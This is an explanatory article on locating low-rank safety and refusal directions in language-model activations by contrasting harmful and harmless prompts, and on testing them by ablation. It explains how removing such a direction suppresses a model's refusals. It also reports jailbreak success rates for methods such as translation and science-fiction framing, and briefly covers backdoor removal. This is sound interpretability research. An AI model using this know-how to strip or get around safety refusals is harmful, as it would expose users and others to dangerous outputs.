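# Low-rank safety directions in language models: finding them by contrasting safe and unsafe prompts and testing them by ablation

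## What is a direction in a language model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that extends a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. For each piece of text, it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes as the computation goes on. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a pattern of change in which some numbers rise and others fall in fixed proportions.

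Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model's activations on harmful requests differ fairly consistently from those on harmless ones. Researchers study this difference by running a set of unsafe prompts and a set of safe ones, together called contrast prompts, through the model and comparing the activations. If a few directions account for most of the difference, the difference is called "low-rank", and those directions span a candidate safety subspace.

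### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 18 and 80 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

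$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The symbol $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. After the last layer, a matrix turns each token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running vector. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can pass information along different sets of dimensions without interfering.

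Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 512th number in an activation to mean anything by itself. This is a good reason to study directions, which can combine all the numbers, instead of single entries.

Before a chat model receives the user's text, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's turn. Researchers usually look for refusal in the closing tokens, the template tokens that come after the user's text. Attention only runs backwards, from a token to the ones before it, so these are the first tokens whose activations can reflect the complete request. They are also the same for every prompt, so any difference between their activations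 must come from the text before them. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activations at the last of these tokens. When Arditi and colleagues compared candidate directions from all the closing positions, the best came from the final token in nine of the 13 models.

The direction depends on the token position it is extracted from. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted a direction for harmfulness from the instruction and a separate one for refusal from the tokens after it.

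### Refusal and how researchers score it

Refusal comes largely from safety training, a later stage in which developers tune the model to give safe responses to harmful queries. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) observed that in the tuning data, words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" consistently fall within the first few tokens of the response. Models tuned on such data have trouble refusing once they have begun to comply. This is another reason to look at the activations just before the response starts.

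*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) argues for judging a model on both how well it resists harmful instructions and how well it avoids over-refusal (declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one). Some refusals come from a separate safeguard instead of the model. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the most common way to deploy such a safeguard is to block a harmful request before it reaches the model and return a fixed message. The model's activations play no part in these refusals.

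Researchers need a way to score refusal to tell whether an intervention changed it. The simplest method is to match stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, among them "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", appeared anywhere in it. They also published cases in which this method fails. One model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round, which was harmless but contained no stock phrase. Another reply opened with a refusal and then complied. Gibberish contains no stock phrases, so an intervention that merely breaks the model can look like one that removes refusal.

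A still quicker variant needs no reply at all. Arditi and colleagues took the set $R$ of tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals, often just "I", and added up the probabilities $p_t$ that the model assigns to them as its first token:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

They used the log-odds of this sum to screen prompts and to choose among candidate directions. This worked for models that begin their refusals with a few fixed phrases, but newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, begin differently. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that Qwen 3 opens its working with "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse. Simple phrase checks may find no sign of a refusal in the first thousand tokens. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) built its phrase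 list for English benchmarks and acknowledges that refusal openings also vary between models and languages.

A harm classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, labels a reply safe or unsafe based on its content, regardless of its opening words. It can also label a useless or evasive reply safe, so a safe label does not mean the model refused.

The remaining option is a language model as judge, working from written instructions. In one widely used scheme, StrongREJECT, the judge records whether the reply refuses ($r = 1$ or $0$) and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score runs from 0 to 1:

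$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied all three kinds of score to eight jailbreak methods, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals. They tested 50 harmful requests on each of three open models. The table gives the share of requests counted as successful jailbreaks under each kind of score.

| Jailbreak | No stock phrase | Harm classifier | Model judge |
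|---|---|---|---|
| All eight methods, average | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction framing | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

The translation row is partly explained by one model's replies, 31 of the 50 selected for scoring, that only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrases but don't help with the request. The model judge's figure is far lower than the classifier's for translation but far higher for science-fiction framing, so neither is always stricter. Several jailbreaks produced more than one reply per request, and the three scores may not have used the same one, which may explain some of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues could not say which score was right because they had no human labels for the individual replies.

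*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did little better than guessing. One judge reached 45% accuracy on one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Agreement among the judges did not make their verdicts much more reliable, and on some requests they were nearly unanimous and still wrong. The human labellers saw only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removes plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result describes contested replies and probably overstates the error rate on ordinary ones.

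Part of the trouble is that people disagree on what to count. The labellers in that study marked a reply as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its information would not work. A scheme that rewards specific and convincing answers may mark the same reply as a failure. Winninger found no consensus in the literature on how to score willing but useless answers, and used two judges, which agreed 84% of the time. Model judges are also better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

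The most awkward problem for experiments on directions is that a judge may err more often on one model than on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case where two systems have the same true harmful-answer rate but measured rates of 46% and 60%. An experiment that removes a direction compares a model with an altered version of itself, and the two may well write in different styles, which could affect how often the judge errs on each. This kind of error would not explain a large drop in refusal, but it could explain a ten-point difference between two methods.

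### Vectors, projection and rank

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and the average activation is (4, 5) on unsafe prompts and (1, 1) on safe ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), an arrow of length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit direction, $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which points the same way.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For a new prompt with activation $x = (2, 1)$,

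$$\hat{r} \cdot x = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$$

Because $\hat{r}$ has length 1, this dot product is how far $x$ extends along the direction, and the vector $2.0\,\hat{r} = (1.2, 1.6)$ is the projection of $x$ onto it. The dot product is 1.4 for the safe average and 6.4 for the unsafe average, so the new prompt looks like a safe one. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, uses this kind of dot product at one layer and one token position as a harmfulness score.

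Subtracting the projection from $x$ leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this remainder with $\hat{r}$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. The same subtraction moves both averages to (0.16, −0.12), although individual prompts may still differ in the remaining dimension.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), though in two dimensions this would be a coincidence. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, mention this as a problem for claims that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions, since random concepts would pass nearly the same test.

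A subspace extends the idea to several directions. It is the set of all weighted sums of those directions, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two that do not lie on the same line. If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the projection of $x$ onto their subspace is the sum of its projections onto each vector, $(v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1 + \dots + (v_k \cdot x)\,v_k$. Winninger defines a refusal subspace as a set of $k$ such directions whose removal suppresses refusal of harmful queries and leaves performance on benign tasks intact.

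Rank is the number of independent directions in a collection of vectors. A matrix with the rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (−1.5, −2) has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the first. Adding the row (1, 0) raises the rank to 2. Real activations vary enough that their rank in this strict sense is usually as high as possible, so in practice "low-rank" means that a few directions capture most of the matrix.

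### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, though a given direction need not represent anything. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by writing an activation $h$ as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present: $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$.

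The classic evidence comes from vectors for single words. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the example that the step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". Such regularities can be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues recount that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis says that a model represents every concept it uses as a single direction. This is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. A plane can capture it, so a small subspace may succeed where one direction fails. The weak form makes the claim for only some concepts. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample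 is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

Results can depend heavily on which concept researchers choose to look for. Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, on a model that had learned the board game Othello. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". Researchers who study refusal must similarly choose whether to label prompts as harmful or as refused.

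*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains why the hypothesis does not follow from the network's design, even though every layer adds to the residual stream. If an experimenter adds a vector at one layer, every later layer processes the changed input non-linearly, so the architecture does not guarantee the outcome. Interventions along a direction often work, but only experiments can show that they do.

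Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that papers often run together: that information is present in an activation in linear form, and that the model uses it to produce its output. Researchers therefore put three questions to a candidate direction, the first about presence and the other two about use:

1. Does the projection onto the direction tell unsafe prompts from safe ones?
2. Does adding the direction to the activations on a harmless prompt make the model refuse?
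3. Does removing the direction from the activations on a harmful prompt stop the model from refusing, as Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 for a single direction?

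## How do principal components give a candidate safety subspace?

Candidate directions and subspaces come from a simple calculation on the activations for contrast prompts. The result can depend heavily on which activations are subtracted and whether the average difference is removed before looking for principal components.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of unsafe prompts and a set of safe ones. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to extract directions, and kept another 32 of each for choosing among the results.
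2. Choose a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt.
3. Run every prompt through the model and record its activation there. Each prompt gives one vector of $d$ numbers ($d$ is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B).
4. Subtract activations to get $n$ difference vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $D$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns.
5. Average the rows, or find their principal components by singular value decomposition (SVD).
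6. Keep the first $k$ directions. Together they span the candidate subspace.

Arditi and colleagues averaged. Their estimate is the difference in means:

$$r = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u} h_i^{\text{unsafe}} - \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} h_j^{\text{safe}}$$

They computed it at every layer and every closing token, which would give 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five closing tokens. They kept the candidate with the best effect on refusal.

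Both options in step 5 predate the work on refusal. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the difference in means to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) did the same for positive and negative sentiment. Principal component analysis (PCA) on contrast pairs comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to honesty, power-seeking, harmlessness and other concepts.

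SVD writes the matrix as $D = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$, written $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are unit vectors in activation space at right angles to one another, and the diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The rows of $D$ have their largest sum of squared projections along $v_1$:

$$v_1 = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i \cdot v)^2, \qquad \sigma_1^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\delta_i \cdot v_1)^2$$

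Among the directions at right angles to $v_1$, $v_2$ has the largest sum, and so on. The squared singular values add up to the total of all the squared entries in the matrix. Dividing $\sigma_i^2$ by this total gives component $i$'s share.

### Three difference matrices

Papers on safety subspaces build $D$ in at least three ways, and the components mean something different in each.

| Matrix | What each row holds | Average of the rows |
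|---|---|---|
| Paired | An unsafe prompt minus its safe partner | Difference in means |
| Safe average subtracted | An unsafe prompt minus the average of all safe prompts | Difference in means |
| Before and after training | Safety-trained model minus base model, on the same unsafe prompt | Average change from training |

When the two prompts in each row of the paired matrix share a topic, length and style, subtracting their activations cancels these and leaves mostly the effect of harmfulness. Zou and colleagues found that PCA on differences could work better when the two texts in each pair were similar in everything except the target concept. Randomly re-pairing the safe and unsafe prompts leaves the average row unchanged, because every activation still enters the sum once. But it changes how the rows vary around that average, and so it changes the principal components.

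Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, does without pairs and subtracts the average safe activation from every unsafe one. The average row is again the difference in means. Something odd happens if we now centre this matrix, which means subtracting the average row from every row:

$$(h_i^{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{h}^{\text{safe}}) - (\bar{h}^{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{h}^{\text{safe}}) = h_i^{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{h}^{\text{unsafe}}$$

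The centred components describe how unsafe prompts differ from each other, for example in topic or length, and do not depend on which safe prompts the researcher picked.

Each row of the before-and-after matrix compares two models on the same prompt, which must be formatted identically for both. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) built this matrix from 200 harmful requests for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, paired with their instruction-tuned versions. The matrix's average row includes everything that training changed on these prompts, and much of that also changes on harmless ones. The matrix's first singular vector therefore matched the difference in means inside the trained model poorly. The cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two unit vectors, was 0.34 for Llama, 0.39 for Gemma and 0.18 for Qwen.

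Nakamura then subtracted the average change on 200 harmless prompts from every row, and the cosines rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50. Some of this agreement results from the subtraction itself, because the average row now equals the trained model's difference in means minus the base model's, so it already contains the vector that Nakamura compares it with.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, isolated safety training better by doing it themselves, on a Llama 3.1 8B model that already followed instructions. They also extracted the components differently. They fitted a rule that predicts the activation after training from the one before,

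$$h^{\text{after}} \approx W h^{\text{before}} + b,$$

and applied SVD to $W - I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. A shift that was identical for all prompts would go into $b$ and leave no trace in $W - I$. In this respect the method resembles centring.

### What centring removes

Take four difference vectors with three numbers each:

$$(4, 1, 0), \quad (4, -1, 0), \quad (4, 0, 1), \quad (4, 0, -1)$$

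The 4 is the difference that all the prompts share, and the 1s are variation from prompt to prompt. The mean is (4, 0, 0). Each vector has a squared length of 17, so the four squared lengths sum to 68. The direction (1, 0, 0) accounts for 4 × 16 = 64 of this total, or 94%, and the other two directions account for 2 each. The first principal component therefore points the same way as the mean.

Centring the four vectors leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), with nothing along the mean direction. Their squared lengths now sum to 4, split equally between the second and third directions, so the first principal component could be any direction in the plane of those two. It is at right angles to the first component found without centring, and a paper that reports "the first principal component" without mentioning centring could mean either.

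The general rule, with $m$ for the mean of the rows, is

$$\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 = n\|m\|^2 + \sum_i \|\delta_i - m\|^2,$$

which is 68 = 64 + 4 in the example. Centring discards the $n\|m\|^2$ term.

Uncentred PCA doesn't always find the mean direction either. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper whose algebra applies to any set of vectors, gives the exact conditions under which it does. First, the vectors' components along the mean must be uncorrelated with their components perpendicular to it. The vectors (5, 1) and (3, −1) break this condition. Their mean is (4, 0), but the longer vector points slightly upward, which tilts the first principal component about 3.6° away from the mean. Second, the sum of squared components must be larger along the mean than along any perpendicular direction. The vectors (1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0), (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) break this condition. The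 sum is 4 along their mean and 18 along each of the other two axes, so the first uncentred component is perpendicular to the mean.

Standard PCA centres its input by subtracting the mean, so applying it directly to difference vectors removes the difference that the pairs share. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, in the extreme case where every pair differs by the same vector, averaging recovers that vector, while centred PCA is left with only zeros and has no first component.

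One remedy is to reverse some of the differences. Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every other difference when they extract what they call functions, such as honesty. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used 4,000 pairs and subtracted in the opposite order for half of them. Reversing the second and fourth vectors of the example gives (4, 1, 0), (−4, 1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (−4, 0, 1). The first coordinates now average to zero, so centring does not change them, and the first component is again (1, 0, 0), with 64/66 = 97% of the total variance. Subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members also works, because it replaces each difference $\delta$ with $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$, which average to zero.

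SVD does not determine the sign of $v$, so the researcher still has to decide which end of the component is unsafe. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* handled the equivalent problem by averaging the scores of differences with a known order and flipping the component if the average was negative. Zou and colleagues use labels to choose the sign. They also scale each difference to length 1 before PCA so that a few very large differences don't dominate the result.

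A subspace can also combine the mean difference with the main directions of variation around it, computed separately. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) wanted to remove a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off, without damaging refusal. They compared activations during refusals of harmful prompts with activations during compliant replies to harmful prompts. Their first direction was the mean difference with its component along the midpoint of the two averages removed. They then centred the individual differences, removed the components along the midpoint and the first direction, and took the three leading singular vectors of the rest, which gave a four-dimensional subspace in total. The three extra directions mattered for their purpose because most of the overlap between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace lay outside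 the mean direction.

Labunets also uses the mean and the centred components, but defines the refusal subspace as affine. It consists of every point reached by starting at the mean and moving along those components. In the four-vector example, this is the plane of points (4, *a*, *b*), which does not pass through zero. The span of the centred components alone leaves out the mean direction, so removing only that span leaves the shared difference in place.

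### Stable rank, effective rank and the choice of k

Two numbers are in common use for how concentrated a matrix is. The stable rank divides the total squared size by the part that the first component holds. The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share $\tau$ of the total, often 95%:

$$\text{sr}(D) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \text{rank}_\tau(D) = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 \ge \tau \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \right\}$$

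The four-vector example gives:

| | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 94% | 50% |
| Stable rank | 68/64 = 1.06 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Effective rank at 95% | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank at 90% | 1 | 2 |

The stable rank needs no threshold, but it depends only on the first component's share of the total. If one component holds half the total and 50 others hold 1% each, the stable rank is 2 and the effective rank at 95% is 46. Both are correct, so a paper could make the matrix look concentrated by citing only the stable rank, or spread out by citing only the effective rank.

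Centring can matter far more on real activations than in the toy example. Nakamura's before-and-after matrices had uncentred effective ranks of 12 for Llama, 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen at the 95% threshold, averaged over layers. After centring, the ranks rose to 78, 76 and 80. The uncentred ranks were therefore low mostly because of a single direction, the average change. The remaining changes were spread across many more directions.

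The change can also appear to have one dimension or a dozen or more, depending on how much of the total the researcher requires the components to capture. When Nakamura lowered this threshold to 80%, the uncentred effective rank in a band of middle layers fell to 1 for Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 for Qwen.

Rank also varies by layer, which a single figure for the whole model doesn't show. Nakamura's figures for Qwen were 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. When Pan and colleagues trained their model on examples of refusals, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. When they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies instead, the effective rank kept rising to the last layer.

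Researchers can set $k$ to the effective rank at some threshold, or fix it in advance, as Zou and colleagues do when they keep only the first component and Kim and colleagues do with their four directions. They can also tune it. *HeadEdit* (2026), which uses a subspace to correct faults such as over-refusal, selects the rank separately for each model. Researchers can also remove more and more directions until refusal stops, though that is already an experiment on behavior.

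Shares of variance describe the activations, not how the model uses them, so they can't replace such an experiment. Later layers apply their own weights to an activation, which can amplify a small component and suppress a large one. If a later layer used only the third number in the four-vector example, the direction with 94% of the squared size would have no effect on it, and a direction with 3% would have all the effect.

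Nakamura's results for Llama show a milder version of this. The unaltered model refused 97% of 100 harmful prompts. Removing the first singular direction in a band of layers lowered this to 84%, while removing only the second gave 99%, and removing only the third, fourth or fifth gave 94%. With 100 prompts, changes of two or three points could easily be chance. So there is evidence that the first direction affects refusal, but none that the second, which ranks next by variance, matters more than the ones below it.

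Effective rank does not reliably predict how a network behaves after its top directions are removed. Nakamura trained a small network with 128 hidden units to follow a safety rule, using several methods that gave about the same effective rank, roughly 40% of the maximum. When Nakamura removed the top 40 directions, one version still followed the rule every time and another followed it only 10% of the time.

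### How many prompts does the estimate need?

A matrix with $n$ rows has a rank of at most $n$, or $n - 1$ after centring. SVD can therefore return at most 128 directions from 128 prompts, even though the activations have 4,096 dimensions. A low rank is informative only if it is well below the number of prompts.

To check this, Nakamura varied the number of prompts at one middle layer. Llama's effective rank was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. Gemma's was 12, 22 and 24. Fifty prompts were clearly too few, but the ranks had nearly levelled off by 200. The check covered only the uncentred matrix. The centred ranks, 76 to 80, might still grow with more prompts because they are closer to the maximum of 199 and come from directions that each explain a small share of the variance.

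Nakamura also resampled the 200 prompts with replacement, 200 times per layer, and the effective rank usually changed by only one or two. The resampled values were at or below the original ones because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. This procedure measures how much the result depends on which of these 200 prompts are included, but not how it would change with a different kind of prompt.

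A single direction can need much less data. Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 pairs are usually enough for theirs, and that for truthfulness, as few as ten examples worked about as well as larger sets. Larger subspaces seem to need more. When *HeadEdit* built a subspace to reduce over-refusal in Qwen3-4B, using 50 pairs improved on the unmodified model, but the improvement only became stable at around 400 to 550 pairs.

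A rough calculation shows why even the mean can be noisy. Suppose that each of 4,096 numbers varies independently among prompts of the same class, with a standard deviation of 1. With 128 prompts per class, the sampling error in the difference in means has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{4096 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{128} + \tfrac{1}{128}\right)} = 8.$$

If the estimation error has length 8 and the true difference has length 24, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the true one. If the true difference also has length 8, the cosine similarity drops to about 0.71. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the error concentrates in the high-variance directions.

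Lower components are even less certain. When two components have nearly equal singular values, a small change in the prompts can rotate both within the plane they span, as with the tie in the centred example. The plane may be stable even if neither direction is, so interpreting the fourth or fifth component by itself requires care.

### When do the mean, PCA and a probe agree?

A linear probe trained to separate unsafe activations from safe ones also provides a direction, its weight vector. Whether this matches the difference in means depends on the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that describes how activations vary among prompts with the same label. Marks and Tegmark compute $\Sigma$ after subtracting each class's own mean from its members. They point out that correcting the difference in means to

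$$w = \Sigma^{-1} r$$

gives the direction used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classification method from 1936.

A small example shows what the correction does. Let the difference in means be $r = (2, 0)$, so the second number has the same average in both classes, and let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} r = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

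The corrected direction lies 45° away from the difference in means. The second number carries no information about the class by itself, but within each class it rises and falls with the first, so subtracting it from the first cancels some of the noise. The subtraction leaves the class averages 2 apart and reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1.41 to 1. The corrected direction is therefore better for classifying prompts, but it gives the second number as much weight as the first, even though only the first differs between the classes on average.

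The two directions coincide if $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks $r$ without turning it. The simplest case is when activations vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$. PCA then agrees too. With many randomly matched pairs and the same $\Sigma$ in both classes, uncentred PCA on the differences finds the top direction of

$$r r^\top + 2\Sigma,$$

which is the direction of $r$ when $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$. If $\Sigma$ is very uneven and $r$ is short, the $2\Sigma$ term wins, and the first component follows ordinary variation between prompts instead. Well-matched pairs help because the shared variation cancels, which shrinks this term.

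Most probes in this field use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights step by step to make the correct labels more probable. Im and Li show that the first step from a starting point near zero approximately follows the difference in means, and that later steps can turn away from it. A strong penalty on large weights keeps the probe near the mean direction for a similar reason. If there is no penalty and a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression moves toward the boundary with the widest margin. Perfect separation is almost always possible with 256 prompts and 4,096 numbers per activation. Marks and Tegmark describe how the widest-margin boundary can tilt away from a concept's direction when another feature partly overlaps with that direction.

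The estimators sometimes agree closely. Tigges and colleagues extracted sentiment directions from the first layer of GPT-2 small, using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives in otherwise identical movie reviews. The difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the logistic regression direction and 0.95 with the first principal component of the activations. These prompts were unusually uniform, so there was little other variation to make the estimates differ, whereas harmful and harmless requests from separate datasets differ in many more ways.

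*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared estimators on 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative activations. Adding the difference in means changed the model's behavior more reliably on datasets where the two groups were better separated. This held whether separation was measured along the mean, LDA or logistic regression direction.

Im and Li found larger gaps when they added each kind of direction to a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and tested it on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors. The difference in means did best on all seven. On refusal, the model gave the target answer 90% of the time with the difference in means, 80% with a probe's weight vector, and 64% with the first principal component of the differences. Im and Li also proved that the difference in means is the best single vector for moving each negative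 activation toward its positive partner, measured by average squared distance. That theorem is about distances between activations, so the evidence about behavior comes from the experiment. The experiment may understate how well PCA works in the form that Zou and colleagues use, because Im and Li's formula has no sign reversal and they describe the method as centred PCA.

Tigges and colleagues ran a similar comparison for sentiment in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They swapped the component along each direction between positive and negative reviews. The difference in means beat PCA on all four of their measures, but it beat logistic regression on only two and did worse on the other two. In contrast, Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means had more influence on a model's true-or-false judgments than the directions from other probes, even though it classified statements about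 as well as they did.

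## How does the choice of prompts change the result?

The difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the unsafe and safe prompts. This includes harmfulness, but also confounds (unwanted differences) such as topic, tone, length, grammatical form and formatting.

If an activation is a sum of feature vectors, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, the size of the problem is easy to work out. Let $v_f$ be the vector for feature $f$, and let $\bar{a}_f$ be how strongly the feature is present on average in a set of prompts. Then

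$$r = \sum_f \left(\bar{a}_f^{\text{unsafe}} - \bar{a}_f^{\text{safe}}\right) v_f.$$

Suppose harmfulness has a vector of length 3 and is present in all the unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones. The topic of computers has a perpendicular vector of length 4 and is present in 90% of the unsafe prompts and 10% of the safe ones. The difference in means then has a component of 3 along harmfulness and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 along computers, so it points slightly more toward computers (cosine similarity 0.73) than toward harmfulness (0.68). Adding prompts in the same proportions would not help, because it only reduces random error. Narrowing the difference in the share of prompts about computers from 80 percentage points to 10 would raise the cosine similarity with harmfulness to 0.99.

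Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this effect on purpose with ten concepts unrelated to safety. They sorted the prompts into five topic groups and drew about 90% of the examples from one group. A direction based on averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. Adding it to the model's activations gave a benchmark score of 0.31, compared with 0.57 when the topics were balanced. Removing the topic component restored the score to 0.58.

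### Unrelated and closely matched safe prompts

Refusal studies usually take their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) follows the method of Arditi and colleagues, taking harmful prompts from four safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. This method doesn't match the two sets by topic. The alternative is to write a safe version of each unsafe prompt, changing as little as possible.

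| Difference between the sets | Unrelated safe prompts | Closely matched safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Remains | Mostly cancels |
| Length, tone, grammatical form | Remains if the collections differ | Mostly cancels |
| Individual words that signal harm | Remains | Partly remains |
| Harmfulness | Remains | Remains |
| Refusal | Remains | Remains if the model answers the safe partner |

Matching each unsafe prompt with a similar safe one can also remove too much from the contrast. Some topics, such as weapons, may make a model more likely to refuse regardless of the exact request. If both prompts in a pair are about weapons, this effect cancels out, even though it is part of the model's behavior. The model may also refuse the safe prompt because it looks harmful, in which case the pair contains little or no difference in refusal.

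Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, guarded against this second problem by checking how models responded to the prompts. Their dataset has 213 groups of four prompts. Each group contains a harmful request and a safe version of it, plus a question the model cannot answer, such as one about a fictional person, and an answerable version. The safe versions are minimal edits that keep the topic, key terms and sentence structure. They kept a group only if all six models they studied refused the harmful request and the unanswerable question and answered the other two prompts.

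This filter makes the contrast clean, but it leaves a dataset in which every harmful request is refused and every safe one is answered, so the dataset can't separate harmfulness from refusal. It also excludes borderline requests on which models disagree. Even so, linear probes distinguished the harmful requests from their safe versions with an accuracy of only 0.82 to 0.86, well below the near-perfect scores common with unrelated prompts. The small number of pairs may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because probes reached 0.95 to 0.96 on the same number of unanswerable and answerable questions.

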